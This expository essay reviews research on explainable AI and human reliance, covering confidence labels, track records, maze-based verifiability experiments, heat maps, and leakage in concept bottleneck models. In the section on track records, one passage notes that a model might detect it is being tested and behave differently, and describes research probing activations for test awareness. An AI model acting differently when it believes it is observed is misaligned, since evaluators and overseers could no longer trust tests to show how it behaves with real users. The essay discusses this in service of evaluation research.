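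The other possible reason is *information overload*. A screen full of weights may leave people with less attention for the apartment itself, so they miss that it has three bathrooms and one bedroom. Participants in the third experiment had already looked at each apartment on its own, so the weights could not distract them from that first look.

To test this, the researchers ran a fourth experiment without the guessing step. Some participants also saw a message pointing out that the unusual apartments might be outliers. People with a clear model were again worse at correcting the mistakes, but the difference disappeared among those who saw the message. Anchoring on a guess can't explain why people with a clear model did worse without the message, because nobody had made a guess.

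Overload also fits what the researchers found when they reexamined the first two experiments. Even for ordinary apartments, people who saw the clear eight-feature model, which put the most information on the screen, were the worst at predicting the model's output and made the least accurate price estimates. However, the researchers looked for this pattern only after they had the idea of overload, and they did not measure what participants paid attention to. They had also considered beforehand that people might follow a model more closely because they understood it. A message that an apartment is an outlier could weaken that kind of trust as well as redirect attention, so the fourth experiment doesn't decide between these explanations.

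Several things limit how much this counts against inspection. Participants had no wrong concept to find, because every fact about the apartments was correct and the model's mistake was in how it used them. A radiologist checking whether a reported bone spur is an artefact has a different and perhaps easier task. The participants were also laypeople, and the evidence about large mistakes comes mainly from one invented apartment.

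The experiments are stronger evidence against the argument that people can read a model and work out where it will fail. People who could see the $350,000 weight did worse than those who couldn't. A warning that the apartment was unusual did help them, but a system could generate that warning without a readable model, by comparing each apartment with past sales.

### Why more trust is not evidence of calibration

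Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, pooled correlations between how explainable an AI system was and how much its users trusted it. They searched three databases for work from 2017 to 2024, found 1,305 records, and kept the 90 studies that met their statistical requirements. The pooled correlation was 0.196 (95% confidence interval 0.174 to 0.218), which means differences in explainability account for about 4% of the variation in trust.

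People tend to trust explainable systems only slightly more. Results varied across studies, and about 78% of that variation reflected real differences rather than chance. Atf and Lewis estimate the variance of the underlying correlations at 0.009, which suggests a range from roughly 0 to 0.4 across most settings. This isn't surprising, because the pooled studies differed in their methods. Some used models that people could read directly, others used tools such as LIME, and the explanations came as charts, dashboards or text.

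Even a precise correlation with trust would not show whether people's trust was calibrated. Suppose people rate out of ten how much they trust two models, one that is right 90% of the time and one that is right 50%. The numbers in this table are invented.

| | Trust in the good model | Trust in the bad model | Average trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Explanation that raises trust in both | 8 | 8 | 8 |
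| Explanation that exposes the bad model | 9 | 3 | 6 |

A meta-analysis of average trust can't show whether explanations help people tell a good model from a bad one. An explanation that raises trust in both models correlates positively with trust, even though people can't tell the models apart any better than before. If an explanation exposes the bad model, and trust in that model falls as much as trust in the good one rises, the correlation is zero, even though people now have a good idea of which model to use.

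The result doesn't support sceptics either, since a small rise in trust might be deserved. Most of the pooled studies measured trust with questionnaires, and the pooled figure doesn't measure how reliable the systems were. Atf and Lewis quote Rudin and colleagues' point that an interpretable model may produce distrust, and conclude that designers should concentrate on making systems trustworthy, even if trust does not follow immediately.

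People may also trust a system for reasons unrelated to any explanation. Atf and Lewis describe a project in Vienna in which residents helped design a tool that displayed their carbon footprints. The residents appreciated the detailed explanation of how the footprints were calculated, but it made little difference to how they used the tool. They trusted the tool largely because they believed researchers had made it, rather than a company seeking to profit from it.

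### Telling people how good a model is

If explanations are an unreliable guide, the obvious alternative is to tell people how well the model performs. Newen, Bodemer and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI*, asked 196 people to imagine choosing software to recognise handwritten digits. Participants saw two accuracy figures for each model and an explanation of the difference between them. The first could be high simply because the model had memorised its training data, while the second, validation accuracy, better indicated how the model would perform on new cases. One model scored 99% on the first measure and 80% on the second, and the other scored 95% and 90%.

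Participants rated the model with the better validation accuracy as more trustworthy, by 0.58 points on a six-point scale, even though the other model had the most impressive single number. Laypeople can evidently make sense of accuracy figures if someone explains what they mean.

But a picture helped people to distinguish two models that had the same accuracy figures. Newen and colleagues showed 100 of the participants a map of the images that each model had classified, coloured by certainty, with some of the images beside it. Those participants put more trust in the model that was uncertain about fewer images, and where those images looked badly written. They were no more satisfied with the explanation than the group that had only numbers, and reported no more trust in it. The result does little to support inspection, because the picture mostly showed the model's confidence, which sceptics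 are happy for people to see.

These participants compared whole models and did not have to decide which individual answers to accept. Someone who picks the better of two models may still accept all of its wrong answers.

*Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which 418 people in the UK used a system that estimates whether a photographed skin lesion is melanoma, a serious skin cancer. Each participant judged 15 predictions. Next to each photograph, they saw a melanoma score from 0 to 100, a reliability score for how similar the case was to the model's training data, and a map of the areas that had influenced the prediction. They rated how much they trusted the prediction, how trustworthy it was, and how accurate they thought it was. The people with the best accuracy estimates received a bonus.

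The study separated what people were told about the system from the cases they met. Everybody heard how accurate it was overall, but the introductions otherwise differed:

- One group saw no example predictions.
- One saw two examples in which the model was confident.
- One saw two examples in which it was unconfident.
- One saw an example of each.
- One saw an example of each and also learned about a limitation. Slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could change the prediction a great deal, even though the lesion was the same.

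Each participant also received one of five sets of cases, and the model was right more often in some sets than in others.

It made no difference whether people saw confident or unconfident examples. The only reliable difference was that people who had learned that a slight blur could disrupt the model unexpectedly trusted its predictions more than people who saw no examples, with average ratings of about 73 and 67 out of 100. Perhaps openly showing a weakness makes a system seem better understood. If so, a disclosure about performance had the same effect that sceptics blame on readable internals.

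Ventura and colleagues measured calibration as the distance between a person's ratings and the system's actual performance, for which they used six benchmarks. For case-by-case trust ratings, the set of cases accounted for about 31% of the variation in this distance on average, while the introductions accounted for about 3%. They conclude that the cases people encounter influence them more than what they hear in advance. This seems to favour track records over disclosures, and it agrees with earlier experiments they review, in which observed accuracy often affected trust and reliance more than stated accuracy did.

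The 31% is weaker evidence than it looks, however. If everyone rated every set of cases at 70%, and the model was right 70% of the time in one set and 50% in another, the ratings would be 0 and 20 points away from its accuracy. The set would then determine how well calibrated people were, even though nobody had noticed any difference between the sets. The raw ratings are a better test of what people noticed, and the set of cases explained only about 6% of their variation.

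The participants also couldn't learn from the system's track record, because the researchers withheld the correct diagnoses. They had to infer its accuracy from the photographs and scores, so it's not surprising that their trust did not become better calibrated over the 15 cases. In the apartment experiments, people learned the real price after each practice round. A fair test of track records would need feedback like that. It would also need to count how often people followed the system, since Ventura and colleagues collected only ratings.

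### Confidence scores that match, and scores that don't

Overall accuracy does not show which answers to doubt, so the sceptics' proposal depends heavily on confidence scores. Fregosi and colleagues asked 184 people to solve 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. Participants first answered on their own, then saw a simulated AI's answer, marked as high, medium or low confidence, and could change theirs. The researchers scripted the AI to be right on exactly half the puzzles. That was accurate enough to make it a useful adviser, because people in a pilot study had solved only about 26% without help.

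The researchers had also scripted the confidence labels. On eight puzzles the label matched the answer, with high confidence in a right answer or low confidence in a wrong one. On seven it was reversed, and on the other five it showed medium confidence. The researchers measured errors of reliance with two indices. The *automation bias* index compares how often people gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one with how often they kept their own. The *conservatism bias* index compares how often people who first answered wrong ignored the AI's right answer with how often they accepted it. An index above 1 means the error was more common than the right response.

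| | Label matched the answer | Label was the wrong way round |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | 8 | 7 |
| Gain in accuracy after advice | 20 points | 2 points |
| Automation bias | 0.14 | 0.46 |
| Conservatism bias | 0.54 | 6.29 |

People gained much more from the same adviser when the labels matched. When the AI was right but displayed low confidence, people who had started with a wrong answer usually kept it.

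These results are what we would expect if people tend to follow confident advice and ignore hesitant advice. Fregosi and colleagues suggest that participants also sensed when a label was wrong, because they rated the advice as slightly more useful when the label was right (2.21 against 2.09 on a four-point scale). But the difference in ratings between high-confidence and low-confidence advice was about five times as large (2.48 against 1.87), so participants seem to have judged the advice mainly by its label.

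The gain of 20 points is also more than we could expect from any real confidence score. Fregosi and colleagues call a label calibrated if it matches the answer in that one case, so in the matching column a confident answer is never wrong. Usually, a score is called calibrated if it is accurate on average. On average, one in ten answers with a calibrated score of 90% will be wrong, and a person who trusts the score will accept the wrong answer too. The matching labels therefore show what people could gain from perfect information, as do the simulated corrections to Koh and colleagues' bird model.

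Misleading confidence labels may also worsen people's reliance on a system more than perfect labels improve it. The researchers combined several patterns of good reliance into one score, which was 0.47 for matching labels, 0.43 for medium confidence (which gives people little information either way) and 0.25 for reversed labels. The comparison is tentative because the three groups contained different puzzles, always in the same order, and some may have been harder. Every participant also saw all three kinds of label, so nobody could get used to a system whose confidence was consistently good or bad.

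Still, the results show that the sceptics' proposal has the same weakness as the case for inspection. A wrong confidence score misleads people much as a wrong concept name does, and it may be harder to catch because people can't check it against anything in the photograph or puzzle. Fregosi and colleagues cite earlier work in which people did better with an AI that exaggerated its confidence, but they warn against using such exaggeration where the stakes are high, because it would also make people more likely to accept confident mistakes.

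### What a track record leaves out

Defenders of inspection reply that a track record covers only the conditions in which someone tested the model. Ribeiro and colleagues' atheism classifier had an excellent record on posts from the newsgroups it was trained on, but it would have done badly elsewhere. Ventura and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which skin-cancer classifiers equalled or beat non-specialist clinicians on carefully selected test images, but their performance varied substantially between datasets and settings. A patient who photographs a mole with a phone at home can't tell from the overall figure how well the classifier will do on that picture.

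Confidence scores have the same limitation. To find out whether answers marked "90%" are right nine times out of ten, a developer has to compare them with known outcomes, and the comparison shows only how the score behaves on cases like those tested. In testing, the skin-lesion model gave a randomly chosen melanoma a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless mole about 95% of the time, but small changes to a photograph could alter its predictions a great deal.

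In the apartment experiments, all four groups with a model had watched it price ten ordinary apartments, which gave them some reason to trust it. They then overestimated the price of apartment 12 compared with people who had no model, even when the model was a black box. People who could see the model's weights overestimated more, but watching its earlier performance had not kept any group from being misled by its mistake.

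Sceptics can answer that developers should test models more widely and warn people when a case is unlike those in the tests. The reliability score in the skin-lesion study is an attempt at such a warning. It compares the activations that a photograph produces, layer by layer, with those of similar training images, and is low when they don't match. People see only the score, so a model's internal representation can help them decide when to rely on the model even if they never inspect that representation.

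A familiarity score would not have revealed the atheism classifier's reliance on headers, though, because the test posts had the same headers as the training posts and would have looked familiar. Wider testing is also less useful if a model detects that it is being tested and behaves differently. This possibility has led some researchers to search descriptions of a model's activations for signs of test awareness that don't appear in its output. A developer could run thousands more tests on such a model without learning how it behaves outside them.

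## The case that inspection helps only when checking is easy

In the apartment experiments, people could read the model but had no quick way to tell whether its price was right. Someone who can see that each bathroom adds $350,000 still has to work out what the apartment is worth. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that most explanations fail for this reason. Fok and Weld hold that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer with less effort than solving the problem would take. Their claim covers people who accept or reject one answer at a time. They grant that explanations may help developers debug a model or auditors examine it.

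### Finding an answer and checking it

In Fok and Weld's main example, a person has to say whether a maze has a route to the exit, and an AI answers yes. The person can take its word or search the maze. But if the AI also draws its route, the person can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall. Computer scientists know many other problems that are hard to solve but easy to check. For example, it may take an extremely long time to colour the points of a large network with three colours so that no two linked points match, but anyone can check a finished colouring link by link.

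A small change to the task can remove the advantage. If the maze has three exits and the person has to say which is nearest, a route to one exit hardly helps, because a shorter route may lead to another. Fok and Weld expect that drawing the shortest route to each exit would help.

The same style of explanation can also settle one question and leave another open. If an AI highlights a sentence in a trusted encyclopedia that gives Einstein's birthplace as Ulm, the reader knows where he was born. If it highlights the praise in a film review, the reader still doesn't know whether the reviewer liked the film, because the review may end by calling it terrible. Fregosi and colleagues warn that a wrong answer can come with a sensible-looking reason, and a right answer with a bad one.

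Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier experiments by whether the explanation let people verify the AI's answer. They judged that it did in five, and in all five the person and the AI together did better than either alone. The same was true in only three of the other 24, and in those three the team also did better than either alone when people saw just the AI's answer and confidence score. Fok and Weld did the sorting themselves, after the results were public, so the pattern is weaker evidence than a prediction made in advance.

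On this view, an explanation that proves the answer doesn't have to be faithful to the model's reasoning. A legal route through a maze proves that the maze has a way out, however the AI found the route. Faithfulness matters more when the explanation can't prove the answer and the reader has to judge the model's reasoning.

### When checking is worth the effort

A person who could check an answer may still not bother. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, treat overreliance as a choice in which people weigh the effort of engaging with a task against the benefit of getting it right. They describe this trade-off in words, but a simple inequality captures it. A person checks when

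p × d × B > c,

where p is the chance that the AI is wrong, d is the chance that checking corrects the error, B is what a right answer is worth to the person, and c is the cost of checking, including any work needed to find a better answer.

Suppose a right answer earns 50 cents, the AI is wrong 20% of the time, and checking corrects nine errors in ten. Checking is then worth 0.2 × 0.9 × 50 = 9 cents on average. If the person values their time at $12 an hour, each second costs a third of a cent. With the AI's route drawn on the maze, checking takes 20 seconds on average and costs about 7 cents, so it is worth doing. Without the route, the person has to search the maze, which takes a minute and costs 20 cents, so the rational choice is to accept the AI's answer without checking.

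An explanation changes this person's behaviour only if checking costs more than 9 cents without the explanation and less than 9 cents with it. In an easy maze they would check anyway, and if the explanation takes too much work to use, they won't check in either case. The reward also matters, because if a right answer earns only 1 cent, checking is worth about half a second of the person's time.

The inequality ignores the chance that checking leads a person to reject a right answer. If that happened with one right answer in ten, the person would lose 0.8 × 0.1 × 50 = 4 cents on average, and checking would be worth only 5 cents, less than it costs. The risk is small in a maze, where a legal route proves the answer is right, but larger when a right answer can come with a bad reason.

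Confidence scores could make inspection more efficient, because the AI's chance of being wrong varies from case to case. In the example with the drawn route, checking is worthwhile whenever that chance is above about 15%. A person with accurate confidence scores could check those answers and accept the rest.

People would still accept some wrong answers, and each would count as overreliance. Fok and Weld consider this unfair. They imagine someone who is right 60% of the time, is unsure of an answer, and defers to an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. Deferring is sensible even if the AI turns out to be wrong. They would call reliance appropriate whenever the AI is more likely to be right than the person, given what the person knows at the time.

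### Testing the idea with mazes

Vasconcelos and colleagues ran five experiments with 731 online participants, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. The researchers scripted the AI to be right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people managed alone in pilot tests. When the AI was wrong, its route crossed a wall.

In one experiment, 340 people saw either the AI's answer alone or the answer with its route highlighted on the maze. Among those who saw only the answer, overreliance was higher in 25-by-25-square mazes than in 10-by-10 mazes. Highlighting the route made no clear difference at either size, but it reduced overreliance in 50-by-50 mazes. The researchers had also predicted a reduction in the 25-by-25 mazes, so they were right about the direction of the effect, but their account doesn't specify how hard a task must be for highlighting to help.

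They then made checking harder by giving 170 new participants the route as written directions ("left, up, right" and so on). In medium and hard mazes, these people followed wrong answers more often than people with highlighted routes did. They did no better than people who saw no route. This is good evidence that the effort of checking matters, because the directions and the highlighting contained the same information.

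In another experiment, 114 people solved hard mazes for a bonus of 1 cent per right answer in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other. They overrelied less when the bonus was 50 cents, and highlighted routes again reduced overreliance. When 76 people could trade pay for help, they gave up about 17 more credits out of 100 for a highlighted route in medium mazes than in easy ones. They gave up about 19 more for a highlighted route than for a written one.

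Overreliance disappeared among 15 people who saw the system's route turn blue from the point where it crossed a wall. People evidently reject an answer when they know it is wrong. But a system that can detect where its route crosses a wall could discard the route without human help, so we learn little from this display about what human inspection adds.

Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, object that Vasconcelos and colleagues measured only overreliance and did not compare people's decisions with those they would have made unaided. People might reject more wrong answers because they reject more answers overall. That seems unlikely in the hard mazes, where highlighted routes also raised overall accuracy, though Vasconcelos and colleagues had not planned that analysis.

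Casolin and colleagues' own experiment shows that an explanation can be readable but hard to check. They gave 274 people advice with highlighted features, similar examples, both, or no explanation. None of the explanations improved reliance over plain advice. People who saw examples relied more on wrong advice, even though the examples seemed to make the model's predictions easier to interpret.

### Making people think before they see the answer

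Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, doubt that people evaluate each explanation. They suggest that people form a general impression of how competent an AI is and use that impression to decide how much to rely on it. If so, making explanations easier to check won't help people who don't check them.

They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. A scripted AI listed the ingredients it had recognised and suggested replacements. In a quarter of the scored questions, it missed the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and so suggested replacing the wrong one. The list was in effect a small inspectable representation that anyone could compare with the photograph.

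Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. For others, the researchers used *cognitive forcing*, which interrupts quick judgements to make people think. These participants had to ask for the suggestion, make their own choice before seeing it, or wait 30 seconds for it.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient to remove when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
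| Followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient to remove | – | 64% | 48% |
| Chose the right ingredient to remove, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Made both choices correctly, all questions | 17% | 35% | 33% |

Cognitive forcing reduced overreliance when people chose which ingredient to remove, but not reliably for the whole decision, which also included choosing a replacement. Even with forcing, people corrected the AI's mistakes far less often than people without an AI avoided making them. Forcing also did not improve overall results. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people chose the right ingredient to remove slightly less often with forcing (about 67% versus 72% without).

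The results are some evidence against the view that easy checking is enough. People could compare a short list with a photograph at a glance, though they also had to know that the missing ingredient was high in carbohydrates. The cost-benefit model can still explain the results if people had little to gain from checking. Beyond their fixed pay, they could earn only a $3 bonus, which went to the best performer in each batch.

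Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 versus 2.64 on a five-point scale). They also rated them slightly lower on trust and preference, but those differences could be due to chance. Across the designs, people tended to perform best on the cases the AI got wrong when using the designs they trusted and liked least. A company that chose its interface by user ratings might therefore choose one that leads people to miss more errors.

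Buçinca and colleagues also compared people who enjoy effortful thinking with people who enjoy it less. When participants chose which ingredient to remove, forcing reduced overreliance from 77% to 57% in the first group and from 50% to 37% in the second, though the second drop could be due to chance. When the AI was wrong, the first group also got the whole decision right more often (11% with forcing, 2% without), while the second showed no reliable gain. But both groups became much better at finding the right ingredient to remove. People who enjoy effortful thinking also trusted and liked the forcing designs less.

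### Heat maps in a factory and in radiology

Professionals may have more reason to check than online participants, and they know what to look for. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) asked 48 Siemens factory workers to find defects in pictures of circuit boards, and 113 American radiologists to find lung lesions on chest X-rays. All of them saw an AI's score for each picture, and some, chosen at random, also saw a heat map of the areas that influenced the score. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of a person's accuracy on pictures with a defect or lesion and their accuracy on pictures without one.

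| | Factory, score only | Factory, with heat map | Radiology, score only | Radiology, with heat map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Right predictions followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong predictions followed | 13.6% | 3.1% | 42.3% | 49.2% |

Easy visual checking is a good explanation for the factory result. Workers had a picture of a faultless board beside each product, so they could compare the highlighted spot on both to see whether a component was missing. With the heat maps, they followed more right predictions and fewer wrong ones, without taking longer. The heat maps also raised balanced accuracy by 6.3 points among online participants with no factory experience, as we would expect if the check requires little expertise.

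The gain doesn't fit the maze results perfectly, because workers without heat maps already did well, rejecting 86% of the wrong predictions. Perhaps the heat map still helped because searching a whole board was laborious and the workers had only about ten seconds per picture.

Heat maps made radiologists more likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. The gap between the share of right predictions they followed and the share of wrong ones grew only from 30 to 33 percentage points. Following the AI more often would improve their accuracy anyway, because it was right about most of the X-rays. A heat map shows a radiologist where to look, but it doesn't make it easier to decide whether a shadow is a lesion, which may be the hardest part of the job.

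The percentages for wrong predictions in both experiments warrant caution because one unusual picture could change them considerably. The AI's published accuracy implies that it was wrong about only five of the 200 circuit boards and five of the 50 X-rays.

### Which representations should be worth checking

If the conditional position is right, inspectable representations should help most when they contain few concepts, when people can see those concepts in the input, and when the task itself is hard. At two seconds per concept, checking the knee model's ten clinical findings would take 20 seconds and the bird model's 112 attributes almost four minutes. "Striped chest" is easy to compare with a photograph, but nobody can confirm "black wings" if the wings are hidden. A description of what a language model is about to write has no counterpart in the prompt. Bird identification otherwise looks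 promising, since most people can recognise stripes but can't name 200 species. A later section discusses two 2026 user studies of concept bottleneck models that bear on these predictions.

Even a short, visible list of concepts is weaker evidence for an answer than a route through a maze, because the concepts can be correct when the answer is wrong, as with the overpriced apartments. The reader also has to know whether the model draws the right conclusion from them.

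Sceptics could accept these predictions but object that they make inspection useful only rarely. If people can easily check an answer, they may be able to find it without an AI, or a program may be able to do the checking. The easy mazes support the first possibility, and the route that turned blue illustrates the second. Fok and Weld themselves believe that most tasks don't allow easy verification. For example, no list of facts about a defendant can settle whether they will offend again.

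The best reply is that a problem can be hard to solve and still easy to check. The highlighted routes helped in the mazes that people found hardest. Easy checking can also make an inaccurate AI useful. Fok and Weld imagine an AI that picks the correct category out of 1,000 for only 10% of images, but whose explanations always show whether it is right. A person who is right half the time alone could accept the AI's correct answers and classify the other images unaided, which would raise their accuracy to 10% + 90% × 50% = 55%. Fok and Weld also argue that a partial check can be worthwhile. For example, a drawing of 90% of the route through a maze may save enough effort to help.

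This reply doesn't cover tasks that are hard both to solve and to check, or jobs that leave no time for either. Vasconcelos and colleagues mention a study of clinicians who had no time to examine explanations for individual patients. The clinicians asked instead for evidence that the tool had been clinically validated, which is the kind of evidence sceptics of inspection recommend.

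## Whether built-in concepts mean what their names say

People can quickly compare a short list of concepts with a photograph, but this helps only if each entry records what its name describes. If an entry called "striped chest" also depends on the colour of the bird's beak, someone who looks only at the chest will misread it. Concept bottleneck models are a good test of this problem because their designers choose the names in advance and their answers depend only on the listed values.

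### From input to concepts to answer

A concept bottleneck model has two parts. The *encoder*, g, takes an input x and produces a value between 0 and 1 for each concept. The *predictor*, f, computes the answer from those values, so y = f(g(x)). When a person corrects a concept's value, only the predictor runs again, using the corrected values.

Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, built a small concept bottleneck model to tell two species of sparrow apart. Its encoder is an existing image network, which they left unchanged, followed by six simple classifiers, one each for "striped chest", "white throat" and four other concepts. Its predictor is a logistic regression, which adds up the concept values with learned weights and converts the total into a probability. The model correctly identified 81.4% of the test photographs.

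Developers can train the two parts in different ways:

- In *independent* training, the encoder learns from photographs with annotated concepts, and the predictor learns from the annotations themselves. The predictor never sees the encoder's mistakes during training.
- In *sequential* training, the encoder learns first and the predictor then learns from the encoder's output, so it can adapt to the encoder's habits.
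- In *joint* training, both parts learn at once, and the developer adjusts them to reduce the errors in the concepts and the errors in the answer together.

Bogani and colleagues trained their model independently. The choice matters because it affects what the concept values come to mean.

### How a chest value can reveal a beak

Imagine two species that both have striped chests and differ only in the colour of their beaks, which isn't on the model's list. (The example and its numbers are invented.) If every concept value were correct, the model could only guess between the two. Under joint training, though, the encoder might learn to give "striped chest" a value of 0.91 for species A and 0.63 for species B, even though every bird has stripes. The predictor could then compute

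score = 10 × (striped chest) − 7.7

and answer "species A" whenever the score is positive. Birds of species A score 9.1 − 7.7 = 1.4 and birds of species B score 6.3 − 7.7 = −1.4, so the model gets every bird right. Information about the beak has leaked into a value labelled "striped chest".

Training can reward this. A common penalty for a prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the truth. Lowering the chest value from 0.91 to 0.63 for half of the birds raises the average concept penalty by about 0.18, but reduces the average species penalty from 0.69, the penalty for guessing, to 0.22. Making concept errors count for more may not prevent this, because the predictor can magnify small differences. With a weight of 280 and a cut-off of 253.4, it would separate 0.91 from 0.90 as well as it separated 0.91 from 0.63, with almost no loss of concept accuracy.

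Someone who reads "striped chest: 0.63" will probably think the model is uncertain about the stripes. If the stripes are obvious in the photograph, they may conclude that the model got the stripes wrong and doubt a correct answer. They will also miss real errors. If mud on the beak of a species A bird lowers its chest value to 0.63, and the model names the wrong species as a result, the reader will look for the problem on the chest instead of the beak.

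Correcting the value can make the prediction worse. A reader who sees clear stripes on a species B bird might change 0.63 to 1. The score becomes 10 − 7.7 = 2.3, and the model switches from the right species to the wrong one. The new value is true, but the predictor had learned to treat high values as a sign of species A. In Koh and colleagues' simulations, corrections raised accuracy overall, though some could still have turned right answers into wrong ones.

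A developer could round every value to 0 or 1 before passing it to the predictor. Both species would then get a 1, which would remove the leak, but the model could no longer tell them apart. Independent training also helps, because the predictor never learns that 0.63 goes with species B. Neither measure guarantees that the encoder bases its values on the chest. Yes/no values can also form a code if some of them are wrong, since ten of them allow 1,024 patterns, but a reader could see those errors.

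### Leakage without anyone training for it

Mahinpei and colleagues described leakage in 2021. Marconato, Passerini and Teso point out in *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2023) that leakage happens even when developers have annotations for every concept, and they give an example based on earlier experiments. Developers train an encoder to output the shape and size of a white figure on a black background, using pictures in which the figure is always in the centre. They then freeze the encoder and train a new predictor on its output to tell whether a figure is nearer the top-right or bottom-left corner.

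Shape and size are irrelevant to the question about corners, so the predictor should do no better than chance. If it does better, the two values must contain information about position. This can happen because the encoder had never seen a figure away from the centre, and so had not learned to ignore position. Joint training can't be the cause, because nobody trained the encoder to help with the question about corners.

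Havasi and colleagues (2022) considered a model that has to distinguish cats from dogs using only the concepts "tail" and "fur". Both animals have both, so the concepts should be useless, but a model can still use their values to tell the animals apart. They attributed this to representing yes/no concepts as fractions. Marconato and colleagues instead attribute it to encoders that respond to things other than tails and fur. These explanations are compatible, because fractions can carry extra information and an encoder that responds to the wrong things can supply it.

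To remedy this, Havasi and colleagues gave the model a second, unnamed route for whatever the concepts leave out. Panousis and Marcos (2026) write in *Clarity* that this reduces the need for the named concepts to carry extra information but makes the model partly a black box. In the two-species example, the beak's colour would go through the unnamed route, so the chest value could stay at 0.91 for every bird. A reader would then know that part of the answer came from something they couldn't check.

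One could defend leakage on similar grounds, since lists of concepts are rarely complete and a strict bottleneck loses accuracy whenever a missing concept matters. That is a fair reason to accept leakage in a model that people judge by its track record, but a poor one if they are supposed to check or correct its concepts.

Marconato and colleagues measure leakage with a question that the concepts shouldn't help to answer. They compare the best predictor that uses the concept values with the best guess without them. In the two-species example, that guess is 50–50 and the chest value gives the answer, so the leakage is one bit, the maximum for a question with two answers. Panousis and Marcos mention another kind of test, which covers parts of the object. If "striped chest" stays high when the chest is hidden, the value must come from elsewhere.

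### Turning one knob at a time

For Marconato and colleagues, a person can understand a model's concepts only if the same name means the same thing to both. They imagine giving the person a set of knobs, each of which controls one thing in the picture that the person has a name for, such as colour or shape. The person turns a knob and watches the model's values. The concepts are *aligned* if two conditions hold:

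- Each value responds to only one knob, and stays the same when the others turn.
- Turning that knob up moves the value in one direction, at least on average.

The person can then predict how the model's representation will change when something they can name changes. This is a stricter standard than the representational alignment that Muttenthaler and colleagues study, which is about how much two systems agree overall.

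The chest value in the two-species example fails the first condition, because changing only the beak moves it from 0.91 to 0.63. A value that responds only to stripes, and so leaks nothing, could still fail the second condition. If it were 0.4 for a plain chest, 0.9 for faint stripes and 0.1 for heavy stripes, nobody could guess what a given number meant.

Comparing values with annotations can't replace the knobs, because an encoder can match the annotations while relying on an unexpected cue, like the scanner mark in the knee example.

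Marconato and colleagues prove that aligned concepts can't leak. They know of only one concept bottleneck trained explicitly for alignment, GlanceNets, which Marconato helped design. It gives no answer when an input contains concepts absent from its training data. But it aligns its values with the factors that produced the data, which may not be the concepts a particular user has. For example, a patient may not understand "intraepithelial", even though the term may be essential to a doctor.

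Even perfect alignment doesn't guarantee that people will understand a model. They may be inattentive or confused, or have too much information in front of them, as may have happened in the apartment experiments. The model may also lack the connections that people expect between concepts. Someone who knows that metal changes colour when heated will expect changing the temperature to change the colour too. But a model can have aligned values for temperature and colour with no link between them, so setting the temperature by hand doesn't change the colour. An ordinary concept bottleneck works this way, so a radiologist who corrects one finding also has to correct any related findings.

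Alignment also does not have to be perfect. People communicate without agreeing exactly on what words mean. A model that judges whether apples are ripe needs to be aligned only on the concepts and values that appear in its explanations.

### Whether two people would agree

Bogani and colleagues built a fraud detector that uses concepts such as whether an email's tone is "operational". Nobody can directly adjust how operational a real email's tone is, so a more practical test is to give two people the same definition and see whether they apply it alike. If they don't, neither can tell the model's mistakes from a difference of opinion.

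Simple percentages exaggerate agreement, because two people will sometimes agree by luck. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the share of cases on which they agree and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose two readers decide whether a concept is present in 100 texts.

| | Second reader: present | Second reader: absent |
|---|---|---|
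| First reader: present | 40 | 10 |
| First reader: absent | 5 | 45 |

They agree on 85 texts. The first reader answers "present" 50 times and the second 45 times, so by chance they would agree on 0.5 × 0.45 + 0.5 × 0.55 = 50% of them. Kappa is (0.85 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.70.

Kappa can be very low when one answer dominates. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), three experts agreed on 92.6% of the annotations they checked, but kappa was only 0.067, because they marked nearly all of them as correct. Those figures imply that the experts would have agreed on about 92% by chance. For a rare concept, a low kappa may therefore reflect a lack of positive examples more than a bad definition.

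People can agree fairly well even on abstract concepts. In *What are They Thinking?* (2026), four people judged whether ambition was present in 397 short examples and whether envy was present in 500. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two people, was 0.75 for both concepts. But the examples came from pairs generated for the purpose, and may have been clearer than ordinary writing.

In *Interpretable Discriminative Text Representations via Agreement and Label Disentanglement*, Wang, Xu and Yang (2026) use kappa to decide which concepts a text classifier may use. A language model compares similar texts with opposite labels and proposes a concept that might explain the difference. Two other language models, from different companies, then apply the concept's definition separately. The method keeps the concept only if their kappa is at least 0.70 and it improves predictions beyond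 what the existing concepts achieve.

A program can check some of the features by matching patterns, such as whether a text contains a final game score. Others require reading the text, such as whether it "invokes a statute without giving a personal narrative".

The threshold implies a limit on how often annotators are wrong. If two annotators each misapply a definition at rate η, independently of each other, and the feature is present half the time, they agree with probability (1 − η)² + η², which makes kappa (1 − 2η)². A kappa of 0.70 means that each is wrong about 8% of the time. But two language models may make the same mistakes, in which case they are wrong more often than this calculation gives.

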